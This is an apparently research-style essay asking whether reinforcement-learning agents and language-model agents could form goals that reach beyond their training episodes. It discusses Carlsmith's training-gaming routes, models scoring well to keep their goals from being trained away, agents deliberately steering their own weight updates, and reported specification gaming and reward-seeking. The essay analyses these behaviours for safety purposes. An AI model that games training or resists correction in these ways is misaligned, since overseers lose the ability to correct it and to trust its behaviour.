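*Non-myopia stories* (2023) extends the argument to ordinary engineering. It describes a thought experiment in which 100 programs each earn reward for the stamps they collect that day. Every 50 days, an outer loop replaces the worst 50 with copies of the best 50, which favours programs that collect more stamps over the whole period. Engineers who try several training settings and keep the best run apply a similar but much weaker form of selection. Choosing the best of 16 runs provides at most 4 bits of selection, the information in four yes-or-no answers. The post leaves open whether such tuning is ever strong enough to matter.

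*MONA* (2025) proposes short-sighted training as a safety method. It trains an agent on the reward for each action alone, so that the agent cannot learn a multi-step plan for cheating its reward. To keep the agent useful, that reward includes an overseer's approval, which takes likely later consequences into account. The results of Krueger and colleagues suggest a weakness. If designers also selected between whole training runs by their eventual scores, the selection could favour the multi-step behaviour that the updates within each run do not encourage.

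The prisoner's dilemma game is harder to use with language models because it tests learning algorithms, and a finished model has no reward to maximise until someone supplies one. Proposals since 2023 suggest two ways to adapt it. The first is to explain the payoffs in a prompt, but the answer might depend on the wording, and a model that cooperates may only be imitating a character who would. The second is to fine-tune the model on the game with γ = 0 and see whether it cooperates anyway. Ordinary policy-gradient training should push it towards defecting, so persistent cooperation would suggest a tendency the model had before fine-tuning. A capable model might also recognise the game, since descriptions of it are probably in its training data.

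*Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs* (Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, 2025) describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning to raise a language model's payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, then made more selfish choices in unrelated tests, such as dividing money with a stranger. Although this resembles a test of whether training rewards helping later episodes, the model's opponent was another player, not its own previous move. If that opponent keeps cooperating whatever the model does, defecting gives the highest payoff over any span of time, so the result cannot distinguish a model that ignores later episodes from one that takes them into account.

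## Whether a goal reaching past the episode could have formed

The usual training of game agents and robots did not reward actions for their effects on later episodes. But a goal can survive training without earning any reward, so this doesn't settle whether such an agent could have formed a goal that reached past its own episode. Carlsmith describes two ways a model might form such a goal.

### Two routes to a longer goal

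Carlsmith uses "training-gaming" to mean deliberately doing well in training by working out what the training process rewards. On one of his routes, the longer goal forms independently of training-gaming. For example, a model learns to collect gold coins and ends up wanting coins over all time, perhaps because it doesn't know that other episodes exist and the wider goal works as well as the narrow one. Later it learns that it is in training and realises that scoring well will protect its goal from being changed. The understanding can also come before the goal, as with Carlsmith's imagined scientist AI, which already knows how its training works when it drifts into wanting to understand as much about the universe as it can.

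On the other route, the longer goal forms because training-gaming earns more reward. Suppose a model's goal is to satisfy its curiosity within the episode, and this earns less than full reward. Training could raise the reward by correcting the goal or by extending it past the episode. A model whose goal is to satisfy its curiosity for years to come has a reason to do whatever training rewards now, so that its curiosity stays intact.

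The main argument that a goal reaching past the episode could form without training-gaming is that goals don't come with time limits. A model given five minutes for a maths problem may simply want the problem solved, and still want that after the five minutes are up. Carlsmith also considers a model that starts with a mix of habits favouring coins, reflects on them, and decides that it really wants as many coins as possible forever. He is wary of relying on this, since many people never reflect in this way, and those who do often still choose short-term goals.

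The main argument against such a goal forming is that it would reduce reward whenever it changed the model's behaviour. If the model spends its five-minute episode writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem this century, it scores badly and training corrects it. Designers can also train against such goals directly, by offering the model fewer coins in this episode in exchange for more after it ends, and training it not to accept. This works while the model doesn't understand its situation, but a model that does might refuse the offer to keep its goal from being trained away.

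The route through training-gaming is also difficult because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, makes tiny changes, each in a direction that raises reward. Making a model's curiosity extend slightly further into the future probably earns no extra reward, because the model still faces modification within that time. Carlsmith compares this to turning a man who wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the far future by slightly adjusting a few of his synapses. Still, he doesn't rule the route out, since people were once equally confident that eyes could not evolve in small steps.

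### Testing the routes on three kinds of agent

Three questions help show whether either route was open to the classical agents: whether any update favoured the longer goal over its within-episode version, whether the network could represent later episodes, and whether an action could affect them. The first question has to compare the two goals because a point scored in this game also adds to the total over all games, so a reward for pursuing one goal equally rewards pursuing the other.

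| Agent | Did an update favour the longer goal? | Could the network represent later episodes? | Could an action affect them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, one game per episode | No | No | Only through the weights |
| Atari, one life per episode | No, updates favoured the shorter goal | Partly, the screen shows what the next life inherits | Yes |
| Board game | No | No | Only through the weights |
| Simulated robot with a full reset | No | No | Only through the weights |
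| Physical robot with an imperfect reset | No | Partly, the camera shows what is left over | Yes |

An Atari agent such as DQN got no credit for rewards in the next game, and its input covered only the last quarter of a second. It processed the opening of a new game like any other image, with nothing to show whether it had won or lost the previous one.

When the software treated each lost life as the end of an episode, the agent could help its next episode, and the screen showed the results. In the earlier example with two actions, training steered the agent away from the action that lost 2 points now and gained 20 in the next life. This setup happened to apply the remedy Carlsmith recommends, which is to offer an agent more reward later for less reward now and train it against accepting.

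AlphaZero comes closest of these agents to having a goal in Carlsmith's demanding sense, because it searches through possible moves and picks the most promising. But programmers wrote that search, and its rules include no game after the current one. A commenter on *Non-myopia stories* makes the related point that AlphaZero plans with a simulator towards a fixed reward for winning, whatever outer process tunes it. The network suggests moves and predicts the current game's result, so even if it had odd preferences, they could affect play only through a search that stops when the game ends.

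For a simulated robot, the answers are the same as for a full Atari game. For a physical robot with a block wedged in its tray, the only thing missing was an update that included rewards from the next attempt. The diving Hopper suggests that such an update can be enough to change behaviour.

None of these agents could have developed a goal reaching past the episode through training-gaming, because their inputs were screens, board positions and joint angles, which contained no information about rewards, updates or weights. A robot's camera might show the person who resets the tray, but nothing in the robot's training would teach it why that person was there. If the environment fully resets and the agent's weights stay fixed, how much the agent values rewards in later games doesn't affect its choices. Changing how much it values them therefore leaves the reward in the current game the same,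 so the gradient with respect to that quantity is zero. Valuing later rewards could raise the current reward only by making the agent play along with training, which requires knowing about training.

### A goal with no time attached

The strongest candidate for a longer goal in these agents is one like "get coins", which doesn't specify a time period. With a full reset, the agent's actions now don't change the expected number of coins in later games, so the best move for this game is also the best for any number of games. Training therefore never makes the agent choose between getting coins in this game and getting coins across many games, and no update can reward or penalise it for having one goal instead of the other.

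This tie depends on counting games and not time. On the five squares, an agent that wants as many coins as possible per move would still drop off the left-hand end from square 1, and training with the terminal flag removes this version of the goal. The only version that training doesn't correct is one in which it doesn't matter how long the coins take.

Training places a tighter constraint on agents that choose by value estimates, because it corrects the estimates themselves. Suppose the estimate for moving right from square 5 included coins from later games. It would be 3.69, while the target with the terminal flag is exactly 1. Every game that reached the coin would pull the estimate down towards 1, even though the agent was already choosing the correct move. A Q-learning network therefore learns to leave later games out of its estimates. A policy network that outputs only action probabilities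 gets no such correction, so the argument that a goal reaching past the episode could have formed is strongest for agents of that type.

*Non-myopia stories* argues that training might settle on a timeless goal because it is simpler, since "maximise stamps indefinitely" is shorter than "maximise stamps until 11:59 pm today". This makes sense for a system that stores its goal as something like a sentence. But an Atari policy maps screens to buttons, and "points in this game" and "points in all games" describe the same mapping. The two goals differ only in what the agent would do if someone linked two games and offered it a trade between them, and its response would depend on how the network happened to treat an unfamiliar screen.

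Carlsmith's definitions also count against reading a longer goal into such an agent. He says a within-episode goal need not mention an episode. A goal counts if the model in practice doesn't care what its actions lead to after the episode, as with a model that wants its answer to be honest and doesn't care what the answer then does. Nothing in the behaviour of an agent that goes for the coin on the screen suggests a goal that reaches past the episode.

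### What the CoinRun agents learned

Training sometimes gave these agents goals that nobody intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, an arcade game in which a program generates the levels. The player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and ends the level. Nothing else earns points. The agents trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always at the right-hand end next to a wall, and they learned to reach it reliably.

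The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They did miss it less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have. Agents trained with the coin randomly placed in as few as 2 per cent of levels were much better at going for it.

To see whether the agents were heading right or heading for the wall, the researchers made the end wall passable. The agents reached it 114 times and went through it every time. The value network, however, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and in a comparison of 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and value network of a single agent therefore had different substitutes for the coin, so phrases like "the agent's goal" need care.

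In another game, set in a maze, the agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes they spent the rest of an episode trying to pick up the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed their inventory. Of all these results, this one looks most like the start of a long-term goal, since the agents were collecting a resource for its own sake. But the keys were lost when the episode ended, and the agents had no way to prevent that.

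"Move right" was not a goal about later levels either. The networks had no memory and saw one screen at a time, so an agent could not tell its first level from its thousandth. Its behaviour also did not fit a goal of collecting coins over all time, because reaching the coin ends the level, and an agent that runs past it loses that coin and delays the next level. Langosco and colleagues define an unintended goal by behaviour, as acting capably while appearing to optimise something other than the intended reward. They state that their work does not show a network learning to run its own search for ways to reach a goal.

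Their account of why unintended goals form also bears on the goal of collecting coins over all time. They think a substitute goal has to correlate with the intended reward in training and diverge from it later, and this goal fully meets that condition. But they also expect networks to pick up substitutes that are easier to learn than the intended goal, for instance because they rely on simpler features or are rewarded more often. Moving right is easy to learn from the screen. Later levels don't appear in the input and give no reward, so a network has no easy way to learn a goal that includes them.

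### Influence through the weights

Resets leave one channel open between episodes. What an agent does in one game becomes training data, which changes the weights it uses in the next game. *Non-myopia stories* points out that a system that wants to affect what happens after an update could deliberately influence the update itself, for example by avoiding behaviour that it doesn't want training to reinforce.

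The influence is real, and the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a policy-gradient agent takes an action with probability p, the action earns Δ more than the only alternative, and a single weight sets the log-odds of taking it. The expected push on that weight is then proportional to

p(1 − p)Δ

At p = 0.5 this is 0.25Δ, and at p = 0.001 it is about 0.001Δ, roughly 250 times smaller. An agent that almost never tries an action learns about it very slowly, so a habit of avoiding that action can persist for a long time. DQN and similar agents have less of this influence over what they learn, because exploration makes them take random actions regardless of which action the network rates highest, and those actions go into the training data.

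All classical agents influenced their later weights through their actions, but doing so deliberately would require more. The agent would need a goal that extended to later games. It would have to know that an update was coming and predict which way its present action would change the weights. It would also have to give up little enough reward that training didn't remove the plan before it succeeded.

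A game agent had no way to acquire this knowledge. Updates happen outside the game and don't appear in the agent's observations. An agent whose software cleared its memory at every reset couldn't compare how it played before and after an update. Each action was also a tiny share of the training data. In the CoinRun experiments, each worker process ran 64 copies of the game for 256 steps at a time, so one action was one of 16,384 in that worker's next round of updates. Training never credited an action for its effect on later weights, except where an outer loop selected between whole learners.

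### The objection to the concept

Carlsmith writes that we can know by definition that training does not directly pressure a model to care about anything beyond the "incentivized episode". A commenter on the section that defines the term called it confused, arguing that we can know by definition what does the incentivizing, namely whatever happens in the episode, but not what the model ends up with an incentive to care about, so "incentivizing episode" would be a better name.

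The commenter's example is a training process that rewards patterns of activity inside a model that indicate concern for the distant future. Every reward arrives within the episode, yet the process trains the model to care about what comes after. It would be odd to call that indirect, since keeping x small also keeps x² small, whichever of the two you control. On this view, it matters how robustly good performance within the episode goes together with caring about more than the episode. The commenter expects that training will rarely force a model to have a longer-term goal, but will often create pressure towards one.

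Nobody had replied on that page by September 2025. Carlsmith partly anticipates the point by admitting that the term is hard to define precisely. But he still uses the "by definition" argument as his main reason not to expect such goals, and the commenter seems right that the argument doesn't justify this. Even if no update responds to later consequences, an update could still make the model care about them.

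The objection changes little for the classical agents. Their reward was usually the game's score or a formula for a robot's movement, and nobody rewarded signs of long-term concern inside the networks. Good play fit the goals "get coins" and "get coins in this game" equally well, so training favored neither. Bootstrapping past a time limit is an unusual case because it counts reward from steps the robot will never take, but those steps would only continue the current trial.

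### The missing tests

Most of this argument is based on how the agents worked. Nobody appears to have tested an Atari, board-game or robot agent for a goal about later episodes. Such a test might matter because, in CoinRun, the agents seemed to want the coin until the researchers moved it.

A test would need an agent whose weights stay fixed and two linked games, say with a lever that removes one coin now and adds three in the next game. But a memoryless agent would see the lever as an unfamiliar object. If it pulled the lever, the most likely reason would be that the lever resembled something it had learned to touch. To distinguish this from a goal, researchers would have to vary the later payoff and see whether the agent pulled more often when the payoff was higher. An agent that sees only the current screen could know the payoff only if the designers displayed the number there and the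 agent had learned to read it. The lack of such an experiment therefore matters little for the simplest agents, because almost any result would have a more ordinary explanation than a goal reaching past the episode.

The question is harder to answer for agents with large recurrent networks, such as OpenAI Five. Their hidden states held plans several minutes long, and nobody can work out everything the network computed from the training rule alone. Researchers could train a small network to look for information about later games in the hidden state, as OpenAI did for the size of the cube in its robot hand work. It would probably find nothing, because the software cleared the state at each reset and the learning target stopped there. But that is a guess about a network with thousands of hidden units, and it deserves less confidence than the same claim about DQN.

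### Language-model agents in 2025 and 2026

Language-model agents face lower barriers. Their tasks are far longer, though the exact length is uncertain. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. Measured in skilled human working time, it is 11.3 hours if attempts at cheating count as failures, 71 hours if METR discards them, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR regards none of these figures as robust. Long episodes don't reward caring about what follows them, and Carlsmith notes that even training on month-long episodes puts no direct pressure on a model to care about the year five trillion. But he suspects that long episodes make longer-term goals somewhat more likely, because a model that has practised thinking about distant consequences has more for such a goal to build on. Stored notes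 also survive the reset, so an action in one episode can change what the agent reads in the next. However, some of the reported gains from memory occur within a single run. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of unfamiliar games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when it could keep its earlier reasoning and a compressed history.

Knowledge of training is the biggest change from Atari agents, because it makes it possible for a goal reaching past the episode to form through training-gaming. It also weakens the remedy of offering the model a trade and penalising it for accepting. Researchers at OpenAI call a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards, which no Atari agent could do. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification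 Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found that every model they tested exploited flaws in its instructions or scoring at non-negligible rates in most of eight settings, five of which had nothing to do with coding. This is evidence that models pursue the score on the current task, but not that they want anything after the task ends.

*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, separates two goals that stay inside the episode. A seeker of reward on the episode wants every action in the episode to contribute to their shared reward. The essay defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, so one episode can span several transcripts. A seeker of return on the action wants only the discounted rewards that follow its current action. The two behave identically when a single undiscounted reward arrives at the end, as is standard for language models, but they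 can behave differently when rewards arrive along the way or when training treats individual actions differently. Classical updates mostly used the return from each action, so if an Atari agent had ever come to seek anything, it would most naturally have sought return on the action. Redwood Research thinks this narrower goal might be safer, since a single action is too little to seize control with, whereas a seeker of reward on the episode could become dangerous if it regarded its whole deployment as one long episode. The essay also describes models whose goal does reach past the episode. These models want to keep influencing what the AI does in deployment and would give up current reward for that.
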